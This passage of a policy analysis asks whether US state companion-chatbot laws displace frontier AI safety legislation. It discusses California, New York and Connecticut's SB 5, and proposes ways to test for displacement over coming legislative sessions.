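State counts can't show how chatbot laws affect the chances of a frontier law, because the result depends on two unusual states, California and New York. Two of the twelve states with chatbot laws (17 per cent) have a full frontier law, compared with one of the other 38 (about 3 per cent). Without California and New York, the result reverses, to none of ten against one of 38.

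California and New York each passed a frontier law and a chatbot law in the same year, but that doesn't show that one led to the other. Newsom signed California's frontier law a few weeks before its chatbot law, and work on the frontier law went back to SB 1047. Both states are also large and Democratic, and California is home to several leading AI developers. These traits set them apart from the other states and could explain both laws. So far only Democratic states have advanced frontier rules, while eight of the fourteen chatbot laws of 2026 came from states under full Republican control. Georgia or Idaho might not have passed a frontier law even if companion chatbots had never been an issue there.

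Connecticut is more revealing because it put both subjects in one bill. Legislators had twice failed to pass a broad AI law. In 2026 they adopted SB 5, which contains rules for chatbots and young users and also protects employees of frontier developers who report dangers. The more popular rules for chatbots and young users may have helped the employee protections pass. But legislators left out safety plans, incident reports and audits, so they may also have settled for the parts that were easier to pass. Only the drafts and the negotiators' accounts could show which explanation is right.

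Chatbot rules may also become more demanding. After Newsom vetoed AB 1064, its supporters turned it into a ballot initiative. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes a California proposal that would require chatbot operators to assess risks to children every year and undergo independent audits. Brennen adds that one bill would have required an assessment before release. These duties resemble those in frontier laws, but they apply to a product and concern children's safety.

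Good evidence of displacement would be a sponsor who dropped a frontier bill after a chatbot law passed, or a committee chair who refused to hear such a bill because the state had "done AI". Finding no such cases would mean little this early. Americans' concern about nuclear weapons had clearly fallen by 1965, two years after the test ban, but nine of the twelve chatbot laws do not take effect until 2027. Researchers could follow the ten states other than California and New York through their next two sessions and compare them with states of similar size and politics that passed no chatbot law. Counting the frontier bills introduced would be more useful than counting those enacted, because the 2026 gap arose in the number introduced.
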